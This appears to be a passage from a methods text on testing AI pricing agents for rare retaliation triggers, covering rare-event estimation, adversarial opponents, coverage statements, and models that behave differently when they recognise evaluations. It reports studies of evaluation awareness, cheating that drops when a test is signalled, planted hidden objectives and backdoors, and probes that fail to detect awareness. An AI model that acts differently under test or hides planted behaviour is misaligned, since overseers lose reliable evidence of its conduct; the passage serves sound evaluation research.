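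Some models stop cooperating in the last round of a game. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 per cent of the time in round 9 but never in round 10, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round 10. A low price near the end of a game may therefore be unrelated to the rival's price cut. The evaluator should also make the same cut early and late in a session, in case the trigger depends partly on the round number.

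Memory can determine how long retaliation lasts. The pricing agent quotes 60 for ten rounds, which is also how long a cut stays in its ten-round record. The agent may have no rule about the length of its price wars and may quote 60 for as long as the cut is in its record. If so, the war will last five rounds with a five-round record and twenty with a twenty-round one. More memory can also make an agent more lenient. Fontana and colleagues found that Llama 2, facing a partner that always defected, kept defecting when it saw the last ten rounds, but returned to full cooperation after about 50 rounds when it saw the full history.

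Changing the agent's instructions can help evaluators explain why it retaliates. If it retaliates just as strongly when told that only the current round counts, its low price is probably an ordinary best reply or a habit. If a warning about mistakes raises the threshold, much as one softened GPT-4's response, the agent is considering why its rival cut the price. If the retaliation disappears under a gentler persona, the operator can fix the problem by rewriting the prompt, though another operator could bring the retaliation back.

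Numbers in a prompt are particularly influential, although wording should not affect a strategic agent. Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompts of 19 trained Qwen3-0.6B agents, and 12 of them charged exactly 1.34 in at least 90 per cent of rounds. A test prompt that mentions a typical price or an acceptable discount could create the threshold that the evaluator then finds.

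Multiplying every price and cost by ten changes the units but not the economic problem, so an agent that reasons about the market should now tolerate price cuts of up to 150. If it still retaliates at a cut of 16, it is applying a fixed number regardless of scale. Doubling sales does change the profit at stake, so it still tests for a profit threshold.

Evaluators need to repeat each combination, because an agent that retaliates a quarter of the time will appear tolerant in three out of four trials. A set of twenty runs would miss that agent about once in 300 attempts, but it would miss an agent that retaliates one time in ten in about 12 per cent of attempts. The runs should come from separate sessions where possible. Tran and Yu's 24 forced cuts for GPT-5.2 came from only eight sessions, and cuts within a session share the same notes and history. When they treated each session as one observation,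 they could conclude only that the agent followed at least 77 per cent of the cut, which was still well above a best reply.

With twenty runs each, the nine sizes take 180 runs and the 13 other conditions take 520. If the evaluator follows each run for twelve rounds, or 22 with the longer memory, the test needs about 12,000 calls to the model, including those for the undisturbed copies. Tran and Yu's work with GPT-5.2 took at least 2,800 calls and cost $109, so at similar prices the test would cost less than $500.

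That is cheap enough to repeat for every new version of the model, and cooperation can change greatly between versions. In Affonso's data, it fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's smaller models, and rose from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 57 per cent for Gemini 3 among Google's Flash models. The evaluator should rerun the full range of sizes each time, since checking only 15 and 16 would miss a new version that also retaliates against cuts of 5. A provider may also update the model without changing its name, so both the test and the deployed agent should use a dated version.

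## Searching for rare triggers and bounding what was missed

An evaluator who has tested an agent thoroughly and seen no retaliation still has to decide what to report. The pricing agent that misjudges prices, with an error of standard deviation 5 and a threshold of 15, starts a price war by mistake in 0.135 per cent of rounds against a rival that never cuts its price. The chance of seeing no price war in 300 ordinary rounds is therefore 0.99865³⁰⁰, or about two in three, even though the agent has a threshold.

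### What a clean record proves

A clean log does rule out high rates. If the agent started price wars in a share p of rounds, all 300 rounds would be clean with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent. The evaluator can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. After n clean rounds, the bound is about 3/n. Lowering it to this agent's true rate would take about 2,200 clean rounds, and the agent would get through that many without starting a price war only one time in twenty.

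If n trials produce no retaliation, they hardly help distinguish between rates below about 1/n. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a sample with no events can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

The calculation also assumes independent trials. If the 300 rounds came from eight sessions and each session counts as one trial, the evaluator can conclude from a clean record only that fewer than about 31 per cent of sessions would contain a price war. Testing many conditions also weakens the bound. With 300 clean runs at each of 64 sizes of cut, the evaluator has to raise each bound from 1 per cent to about 2.4 per cent to have 95 per cent confidence in all 64 at once.

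The most important limit is that the bound holds only for the distribution of situations the evaluator tested. Suppose the deployed agent meets a rival that cuts its price by 10 in one round out of ten. The agent starts a price war after 16 per cent of those cuts, so its overall rate of starting price wars rises to 1.7 per cent a round. That is above the 1 per cent bound, although the agent hasn't changed and the evaluator's arithmetic was correct.

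### Splitting a rare event into commoner ones

Measuring a small rate takes far more data than bounding it. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) shows that the number of samples needed for a given accuracy is inversely proportional to the probability being estimated. Estimating a probability of one in 10,000 with a standard error of 10 per cent of the estimate takes a million samples. Estimating the pricing agent's false-alarm rate with the same relative error takes about 74,000 rounds.

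Subset simulation reduces this cost. The engineers Siu-Kui Au and James Beck developed it to estimate how likely tall buildings and bridges are to fail in an earthquake. It treats a rare event F as the end of a chain of commoner events, each containing the next:

P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × P(F given F₂).

To apply it to the pricing agent, the evaluator needs a simulator that controls the agent's errors and a score that ranks the rounds. Here the score is the agent's estimate of the cut.

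1. The evaluator runs 200 ordinary rounds and keeps the 20 with the highest scores. The cut-off will be an estimated cut of about 6.4.
2. Small random changes to the errors in those 20 rounds produce 180 new ones. The evaluator rejects any change that takes the estimate below 6.4, and accepts the rest at rates that preserve the original distribution of errors. The 200 rounds now represent the top tenth. The best 20 of them have estimates above about 11.6.
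3. The evaluator repeats the process from those 20. Of the resulting 200 rounds, about 27 have an estimate above 15 and start a price war.

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 27/200 = 0.00135, from 560 rounds. Its standard error is at best about 35 per cent of the estimate, and direct sampling would need about 6,000 rounds to match that. The saving grows as the event becomes rarer. With a threshold of 20, five stages totalling 920 rounds would replace about 165,000 rounds of direct sampling.

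*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) applied subset simulation to language models. Its method, RARETRAP, needs only a model's replies. It draws 200 random numbers, converts them into a 40-token prompt using a second model's vocabulary, and scores the reply. Small changes to the numbers then produce related prompts for the next stage.

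The researchers tested RARETRAP on ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Using 3,700 queries, they estimated that Sonnet at high reasoning effort produces more than 20,000 tokens in response to about one prompt in 3,000. The same number of direct samples would have contained about one such reply. In four cases where the researchers also sampled directly, the average RARETRAP estimate fell within the direct method's margin of error. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that those comparisons covered.

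The estimates depended heavily on where the prompts came from. One Nvidia model wrote over-long replies to 55 per cent of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but to only 0.9 per cent of those built from another model's. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under a fixed set of prompts, not as a prediction of how often users will see the behaviour. They studied only over-long and repetitive output, and retaliation is a harder case because of how the method scores replies.

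### Why a sharp threshold defeats the ranking

Replies come in every length, so RARETRAP can always rank one above another. In the Sonnet run, the cut-offs rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, 8,118 and then 20,000. The pricing agent produces no intermediate scores if the evaluator sees only its quotes and scores each run by the total response. The score is 0 until the agent crosses its threshold and 400 afterwards.

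There is a 76 per cent chance that every score in the first 200 rounds is 0, which leaves no top tenth to keep. Suppose the program breaks the tie by keeping 20 rounds at random. The next 200 rounds will be no closer to the threshold than the first 200, but the program will already have multiplied its estimate by 0.1. If the same thing happens again and one price war then occurs in the third batch, the estimate will be 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/200 = 0.00005, which is 27 times too low.

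Walter (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables*, explains that the usual estimator is inconsistent when the score has jumps, so more samples may not bring it closer to the true value. It can also stall at an intermediate level or return zero. Walter's corrected versions remove the bias by counting tied scores, but they can't guide the search, and when the score has only two values they amount to direct sampling. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that ties can bias their estimates and leave the correction to future work.

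### Scores that rise before the agent retaliates

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) state in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that a search needs a signal that varies informatively among runs in which the event did not happen. They keep this signal separate from the definition of the event, so retaliation can still be defined as yes-or-no while a smoother signal guides the search.

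One option is to rank simulated histories by the size of the rival's deviation, measured as its largest cut or the total of its recent cuts. The evaluator then works up from small deviations to large ones, but the last stage must still count actual retaliation. *SCARCE* (2026), another paper on rare failures, notes that the chain of stages gives the right probability only if its final event is the true failure. An evaluator who ends the chain at "a cut above 15" measures how often rivals make large cuts, not how often the agent retaliates.

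For single cuts, the evaluator can more simply multiply the frequency of each size of cut by the agent's measured chance of retaliating against it, then add the results. Ranking by size is more useful for long histories, which have too many combinations to test separately.

Size can also lead the search away from the trigger that matters most. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2017) gives an example of a system with two independent parts, which fails if one part exceeds 5 standard deviations or the other falls below −4. The second failure is over a hundred times as likely. When the score rose steadily towards both failures, subset simulation correctly estimated the total failure probability at about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Breitung then made the score nearly flat on the way to the second failure, without changing which cases counted as failures. The samples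 then moved towards the first failure, and the estimate fell to 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ without any warning in the output.

An agent could easily have two triggers of this kind, such as one very large cut and a long run of small ones. A score based on the largest cut would steer the search towards the first trigger, even if rivals set off the second far more often. Repeating the search does not reliably find both. In another of Breitung's examples, with four equally likely ways to fail, only nine of fifty runs found all four. Evaluators should therefore search with several different scores and compare the results.

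A second candidate is the probability that the agent assigns to a retaliatory action. A language-model agent may quote 100 every time, but its probability of quoting 60 may be one in a billion after a cut of 5 and one in a million after a cut of 12. An evaluator who can read these probabilities can use them to rank runs in which the agent's quotes are identical. For a Q-learner, the gap between its estimated values for quoting 100 and 60 could serve the same purpose.

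This score works only if the probability rises before the agent crosses the threshold. An agent that applies an exact rule may give 60 the same tiny probability at every cut up to 15. If the agent reasons before quoting, the probability also depends on what it has written so far. The ideal score would be the chance that the agent will end up retaliating, given its reasoning so far, but Yang and colleagues show that computing this is as hard as the original problem. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal activity as a substitute. The method periodically shifts sampling towards partial outputs that appear more likely to end in the rare event.

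When an agent takes many steps, evaluators can guide the search with a condition that must be met for the failure to occur. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes data. Any attempt to delete data can serve as the signal, even though most attempts fail for lack of permission. They argue that including harmless cases in the signal mainly wastes samples, while leaving out some real failures can badly distort the estimate. For the pricing agent, "any quote below 100" would be a safer signal than "a quote of exactly 60".

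### Forecasting from the highest probabilities

An evaluator may also extrapolate from tests in which nothing went wrong. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each test query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model shows the behaviour in response to that query, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of how rare it is. Extending the line gives an estimate of the highest elicitation probability among many more queries.

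The researchers tested the method on Claude models, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions. They used at most 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Of these forecasts, 72 per cent were within a factor of ten of the actual value, and 34 per cent were too low. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power and resisting shutdown, where the researchers varied the system prompt. They assumed throughout that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries.

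For a pricing agent, each query is a history of the rival's moves, and its elicitation probability is the chance that the agent starts a price war next. Suppose the rival's cuts follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 2, so larger cuts are rarer. The table shows the method's results for the agent that misjudges prices and for the original agent, which sees them exactly.

| | Agent that misjudges prices | Agent that sees prices exactly |
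|---|---|---|
| Chance of a price war after a cut of 9.2 (exceeded once in 100 rounds) | 12% | 0 |
| After a cut of 13.8 (once in 1,000) | 41% | 0 |
| Forecast for a cut of 23 (once in 100,000) | 84% | None possible |
| True chance at a cut of 23 | 95% | 100% |

The forecast for the first agent is good because its chance of retaliating rises gradually and the test set already contains part of the rise. For the second agent, about 58 per cent of test sets of 1,000 rounds would contain no cut above 15, so every probability in them would be zero and there would be no rise to extend. But a deployment of 100,000 rounds would contain about 55 cuts above 15. If the agent instead started a price war with a constant probability of one in a million below its threshold, the ten highest scores would be equal, and the forecast would stay at one in a million for any number of rounds.

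Extrapolation therefore fails for a step-like policy unless the test set includes situations beyond the step. Before relying on a forecast, the evaluator should check that the highest probabilities rise with the size of the deviation, and force a few deviations well outside the test range to see whether the extrapolated line still fits.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton call the general task low probability estimation. Given a model and a precisely defined distribution of inputs, the task is to estimate the probability of an output that random sampling would almost never produce. They tested estimation methods on transformers of one, two and four layers, where the output was a particular next token with a true probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, and they checked the estimates against about 4.3 billion random samples.

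Their most accurate methods used importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common in the sample and then corrects for the oversampling. In the pricing example, the evaluator could draw the agent's errors from a distribution centred on 15 instead of 0, so that half the rounds would start a price war. Each price war is then weighted by how likely its error was under the original distribution relative to the new one, so an error of exactly 15 counts as about 0.011 of a price war. Reaching a standard error of 10 per cent takes about 340 rounds with this method, compared with 74,000 by direct sampling.

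The estimate can miss a trigger that the new distribution hardly ever reaches. If the agent also started a price war whenever it believed its rival had raised its price by more than 15, the true false-alarm rate would double to 0.27 per cent. But errors drawn from the new distribution, which is centred on 15, would almost never fall below −15, so the estimate would stay at 0.135 per cent and look just as precise.

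Yang and colleagues change the model instead of its input. They adjust a copy's weights until the event becomes common, sample from the copy, and weight each output by how likely the original model was to produce it. They tested the method on two small models and more than 300 events, some with a probability of one in a billion. For the rarest group, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling. They hold the prompt fixed, so for a pricing agent the result would be the chance of a price war after one particular history. Wu and Hilton instead vary the input to a model that always picks its top-ranked token. If an agent and its rivals both behave randomly, an evaluator has to account for randomness in both the agent's inputs and its outputs.

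Wu and Hilton's other approach, activation extrapolation, can estimate how often the event occurs without finding any input that triggers it. One version records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns n records into n² artificial ones, and counts how many of these would produce the rare output. In their tests, the method was less accurate than importance sampling but better than random sampling.

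Estimating a trigger's probability without finding the trigger matters most when it is very hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can feasibly work out which input gives a chosen output. The probability of that output is still easy to estimate by treating the hash's output as random. An agent that retaliates only against one exact sequence of moves presents a similar search problem.

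*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) combines the two lines of work. It applies a method related to subset simulation to the model's internal activity, where the score can vary smoothly even though the input is text. Searching over inputs often finds no trigger for the rarest outputs and returns an estimate of zero. The recombination method avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, because parts that are uncorrelated may still depend on each other. The new method had less bias in the one-layer and four-layer models, but the recombination method could perform better when Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates.

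An evaluator deciding whether to release an agent would usually prefer the overestimate, since a false alarm leads to more testing while a missed trigger leads to a price war. But none of these results concerns retaliation, and Wu and Hilton studied only single-token outputs from very small models. Reading internal activity may also fail to reveal a step-like policy. If an internal feature responds only to cuts above 15, records from smaller cuts contain no trace of it, so recombining those records will not reveal it.

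### Training an opponent to provoke the agent

An evaluator can train a second agent to search for situations where the target agent behaves badly, instead of sampling situations. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argued for this kind of adversarial testing because standard evaluation of reinforcement-learning agents is so inefficient at finding rare catastrophic failures that it can create a false sense of safety. The closest recent case is *Profit is the Red Team* (2026), which trains an opponent to earn as much as it can from a target agent in repeated two-player economic games. The opponent learns only from the payoffs, so nobody has to judge whether the target behaved badly.

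What such an opponent finds depends on its reward. An opponent rewarded for profit has an incentive to avoid retaliation. Against the original pricing agent, it would probably settle at 85, so the evaluator would at least know to test 84. To search for retaliation directly, the evaluator can reward the opponent for the difference between the agent's quotes and those in an undisturbed copy.

This reward has the same flat region that makes subset simulation fail. The opponent earns nothing until it happens to trigger the agent, so it can't learn what works before then. A simple trigger is still easy to find, since an opponent that tries random whole-number cuts from 0 to 64 will exceed 15 about three times in four. But if the agent is triggered by only one four-round sequence of prices, with 15 possible prices in each round, each random attempt has a one in 50,625 chance of finding it.

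A successful search proves that a trigger exists, and the evaluator can replay the trigger to confirm the result. The search doesn't show how often ordinary partners would set it off. Jones and colleagues note that an optimised search can find behaviour too rare to occur in practice, and that it can also miss behaviour by searching the wrong kind of input or getting stuck on a poor solution.

Wu and Hilton point out that a search can also yield a probability if the evaluator can calculate how likely each input was under both the search and the original distribution. Suppose a trained opponent cuts its price by 20 in half its rounds, ordinary rivals do so once in 1,000, and the agent always retaliates. Each price war counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and the average over all rounds is 0.001, the correct rate for ordinary rivals. This works only if the opponent chooses its moves at random with known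 probabilities and has some chance of making every move that ordinary rivals make.

A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret on its own. Evaluators can learn more from it by running the same search on agents in which they have deliberately planted retaliation thresholds. If the search finds nine out of ten of those, finding nothing in the real agent is some evidence that it has no threshold, at least none with triggers similar to the planted ones.

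### Wording a coverage statement

A test report should state which situations the evaluator covered and what the results imply for those situations. For the original pricing agent, a large set of tests limited to cuts of 10 or less could support this statement:

Evaluators ran a frozen copy of agent version 2.1 from 3,000 histories drawn independently from last year's trading log. They followed each run for 12 rounds, counting any quote below 90 as a possible price war, and saw none. For histories drawn the same way, the chance of such a quote within 12 rounds is below 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The rival in the log never cut its price by more than 10. In separate forced tests, the agent did not respond to single cuts of 1 to 10, or to the same cuts repeated for up to 16 rounds. A trained opponent limited to cuts of up to 10 found no trigger in 50,000 rounds. The same search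 found 18 of 20 thresholds planted within that range. Evaluators tested no cut above 10, no sequence of unequal cuts except those the trained opponent tried, and no rival other than the one in the log.

Every sentence in it is true of an agent that starts a ten-round price war when a rival cuts prices by 16. A reader who expects rivals to cut by 20 can see that the tests didn't cover that case and ask for more tests.

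The statement reports the sampled histories separately from the forced tests because only the sampled histories can support a claim about probability. The forced tests and the trained opponent show which deviations the evaluators tried, but evaluators can't add them to the 3,000 runs to make the bound look tighter. The result also depends on the definition of a possible price war, since an agent that retaliated by quoting 95 would have passed.

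If evaluators find a trigger, their statement should give the smallest deviation that set it off, the agent's response, and the number of times they reproduced it. Any estimate of how often partners would set it off should go in a separate sentence, with the assumed distribution of partner behaviour. Evaluators need a new statement if the model version, the prompt or the group of rivals changes, because the old bound applies only to the agent and situations named in the old statement.

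## Testing agents that may behave differently under evaluation

A coverage statement assumes that the agent would respond to the same situation in the same way after release. A language-model agent might not, because its input can contain signs that it is being tested. If an evaluator sees no retaliation, the tests may never have presented the trigger, or they may have presented it and the agent held back because it believed it was being tested.

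Suppose the pricing agent starts a price war after any cut above 15 unless it recognises a test, and it recognises 95 per cent of tests. An evaluator who forces a cut of 20 in twenty separate runs has a 36 per cent chance of seeing no price war. If the agent recognises every test, more runs won't reveal one either. More varied cuts can find a trigger that earlier tests missed, but they don't prevent recognition, which depends on what else the agent can see. A Q-learner that sees only last round's prices cannot tell a test from deployment when those prices are the same.

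### How often models recognise tests

One way to measure test recognition is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models this way on 746 transcripts, 413 of them from tests. Each model's score is its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of the three large developers scored highest in its family.

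The scores depend partly on the method. A set of questions that works well for one model can lower another's score by up to 0.08. Every model also tended to rate conversations written by Claude as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on what models notice without being asked, but that holds only if the models answer honestly.

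A more common method is to count how often a model mentions being tested in its reasoning, but this can be misleading. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent. But Opus 4.5 raised the possibility unprompted in 11.0 per cent of runs, and Opus 4.6 in only 2.3 per cent. An evaluator who only read the models' reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

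Some evaluators don't trust results from models that seem to recognise they are being tested. Anthropic said it withheld full results from three scenarios meant to elicit blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes because Claude Haiku 4.5 had shown clear signs of recognising all three as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of another model for the same reason.

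### What recognition does to behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would in deployment. The most direct way to find out whether recognition changes its behaviour is to run the same task with and without a sign that it is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment used a single environment and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that a result for one version may not hold for the next.

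What an agent thinks a test measures may affect its behavior more than knowing it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's objective changed its results substantially, in one direction if the stated objective was correct and in the other if it was wrong. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar effect in Qwen3-32B, which complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as tests of its ability to follow instructions than as tests of its boundaries.

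A test can overstate retaliation as well as hide it. A pricing agent may fight harder than it would in a real market if it thinks the evaluator is measuring profit, or ignore a price cut of 20 if it thinks the evaluator is measuring restraint. It might also start a price war because it believes no real firm will suffer. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) describes this pattern for harmful requests, which models sometimes carry out more readily when the consequences seem unreal.

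Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Knecht and colleagues in which models' answers changed little when statements about being tested were added to their reasoning or removed from it. But those statements may not be what makes models behave differently in tests. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to write a certain kind of code annotation more often in tests. After they removed every detectable mention of testing from the reasoning, the gap between test and deployment was still 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another.

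Developers have begun to report how often awareness of a test influences a model's choices. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of transcripts showed internal signs of this influence, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction. The objection is fair, because nobody can correct a test result for the effect without knowing both.

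### Making a test resemble deployment

Agents can easily recognise many tests from their format. GPT-5.2's reasoning suggested that it relied on cues such as exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called solution.py. Removing these cues is worthwhile, but realistic detail may not be enough. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that recognition depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the scenario was.

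Convincing product names and invoices may therefore do little to make the test seem real to the pricing agent if the rival cuts its price by exactly 20 for one round and returns to 100 for no apparent reason. The evaluator could present the cut as a clearance sale. But an agent might excuse a sale and still punish an ordinary undercut, so the more plausible test could fail to provoke the retaliation the evaluator is looking for.

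OpenAI's deployment simulation starts from real conversations instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Take a representative sample of recent conversations with an earlier model, with identifying information removed.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next response.
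4. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds.
5. After release, repeat the counts on real traffic and compare them with the forecast.

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked, classified 5.1 per cent of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real ones and at least 98.9 per cent of runs from each group of conventional tests. The simulations also gave useful forecasts of misbehaviour rates, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of about 21, for a kind of misbehaviour predicted to occur 1.7 times per 100,000 responses that actually occurred 35.2 times. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

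Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, since an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems. The researchers had a second model invent the tools' replies. When a judge model had to pick the real run from a pair, it wrongly chose the simulated one only 11.6 per cent of the time. That error rate rose to 49.5 per cent, close to chance, when the second model could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool replies and read-only network services.

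Replaying a log makes an agent less likely to recognise that it is being tested, but it can't show how the agent responds to a trigger that isn't in the log. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If rivals cut by more than 15 once in a million rounds, a replay of 200,000 rounds has an 18 per cent chance of including such a cut.

An evaluator can make a test harder to recognize by editing a real log. For example, if the rival last quoted 100, the evaluator can change that quote to 80 and have the agent respond. The evaluator should also show edited and unedited logs to separate copies of the agent and ask which look like tests, in case the edit is noticeable. One response is enough to reveal the start of a price war, but measuring its length requires simulating the rival for the next ten rounds, and each simulated round gives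 the agent another chance to notice something odd.

### Comparing the same cut with and without a cue

To measure how much recognition changes retaliation, the evaluator can add a test cue to half the runs of a forced-deviation test. Here the cue is a line in the prompt stating that the session tests fair dealing, and the figures are invented averages of the agent's next quote:

| | Rival keeps to 100 | Rival cuts by 20 | Response to the cut |
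|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Cue | 98 | 92 | 6 |

In the runs without a cut, the cue slightly lowers the agent's price, so the evaluator should compare the two responses rather than the two quotes of 60 and 92. An ordinary best reply to this cut would be a response of about 6 to 9. The cue therefore changes the agent's reaction from punishment to ordinary competition.

If the two responses are the same, being tested may not affect the agent's behaviour, or the agent may have recognised the test even without the cue. GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all of the conventional tests without a label, so the comparison is most informative when it starts from a replayed history that the agent seldom identifies as a test. The evaluator should also try several cues, including ones that name different objectives, because a bare announcement had no significant effect in Hsu and Arnesen's experiment.

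The comparison needs a fair number of runs if the agent acts at random. With 100 runs of each kind, a fall in the retaliation rate from 80 to 60 per cent has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

### What access to a model's internals can add

An evaluator who can read a model's internal activity might detect that the model recognizes a test even when it never says so. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which scores how far the activity points in a chosen direction. Heidari and colleagues derived such a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an evaluator. In each of six open-weight models, the best probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7, but its scores hardly predicted which prompts would lead the model to mention a test.

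A method that tells two sets of prompts apart may, however, be detecting differences in subject and style rather than whether the model recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues wanted a label for each response, so they trained the model Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign to its answer whenever it took the prompt for a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then checked whether three methods could predict the sign from the model's activity before it appeared. Across four sets of prompts, the best versions of these methods had median AUROCs of 0.66 (linear probes), 0.72 (a method that translates activity into words) and 0.63 (a second model trained to answer questions about the activity). On one of the sets, none of the three did better than chance.

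The sign is an imperfect label, because the model added it to nearly all multiple-choice exam questions but seldom to agent tasks, even when the prompt identified them as tests. Still, the results are a good reason not to clear a pricing agent just because a probe found no evidence that it recognized the test.

Evaluators can also change an agent's internal activity and observe how it behaves, without having to detect whether it recognizes the test in each run. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn discusses a similar experiment by Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers suppressed features associated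 with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

For the pricing agent, the evaluator would suppress the direction associated with tests and repeat the price cut of 20. If a price war follows, the earlier clean result probably depended on the agent recognizing the test. But strong adjustments can also damage a model, and one model that Heidari and colleagues studied began returning empty responses. The evaluator should therefore include runs without a price cut, and runs with an equally strong adjustment in a random direction.

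A failure to provoke retaliation this way is weaker evidence, because the agent may still recognise the evaluation after the adjustment. When Donnelly and colleagues pushed their model's activity towards deployment, the section sign still appeared on 91 per cent of questions from one exam. Telling the model in the prompt that this was not an evaluation reduced the figure to 0.1 per cent.

### Audits of models with planted behaviour

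Researchers have tested their own methods by planting a behaviour in a model and asking investigators to find it. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) showed that deceptive behaviour tied to a planted trigger could survive safety training. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a hidden objective and gave it to four teams who did not know the objective, and three of the teams found it. This result covers only one objective in one model, so it gives little idea of how often the methods would succeed elsewhere.

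For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, in two ways, and used two methods to train the models not to admit to them. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its planted behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58 per cent.

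One planted behaviour resembles a retaliation rule that depends on the partner, because the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. With a tool that had the model write the user's side of the conversation, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The users the model invented often claimed to work at Anthropic, so the investigator knew to vary the user's employer. An evaluator could likewise have a pricing agent write the rival's next moves, then test how the agent responds to any unusual ones.

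Access to internals helped less than these tools did, and extra tools sometimes made the investigator perform worse because it pursued false leads. Success also depended heavily on the target's training. The average success rate across tools was 51.3 per cent for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2 per cent for the hardest.

All 56 models had something to find, so these figures don't show how often the investigator would wrongly report a finding in a model that had nothing to find. An evaluator also needs to know that false positive rate before reporting that a pricing agent has a retaliation threshold.

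### Measuring a test's power with planted thresholds

To measure both missed thresholds and false alarms, one team builds some agents with known retaliation thresholds and some with none. The agents without thresholds should include some that make ordinary best replies, since these are easy to mistake for punishers. Before handing the agents over, the first team has to confirm that each planted rule works, because a rule the agent never learned would otherwise count as a miss. A second team then runs the full test procedure without knowing which agents have thresholds or how many do.

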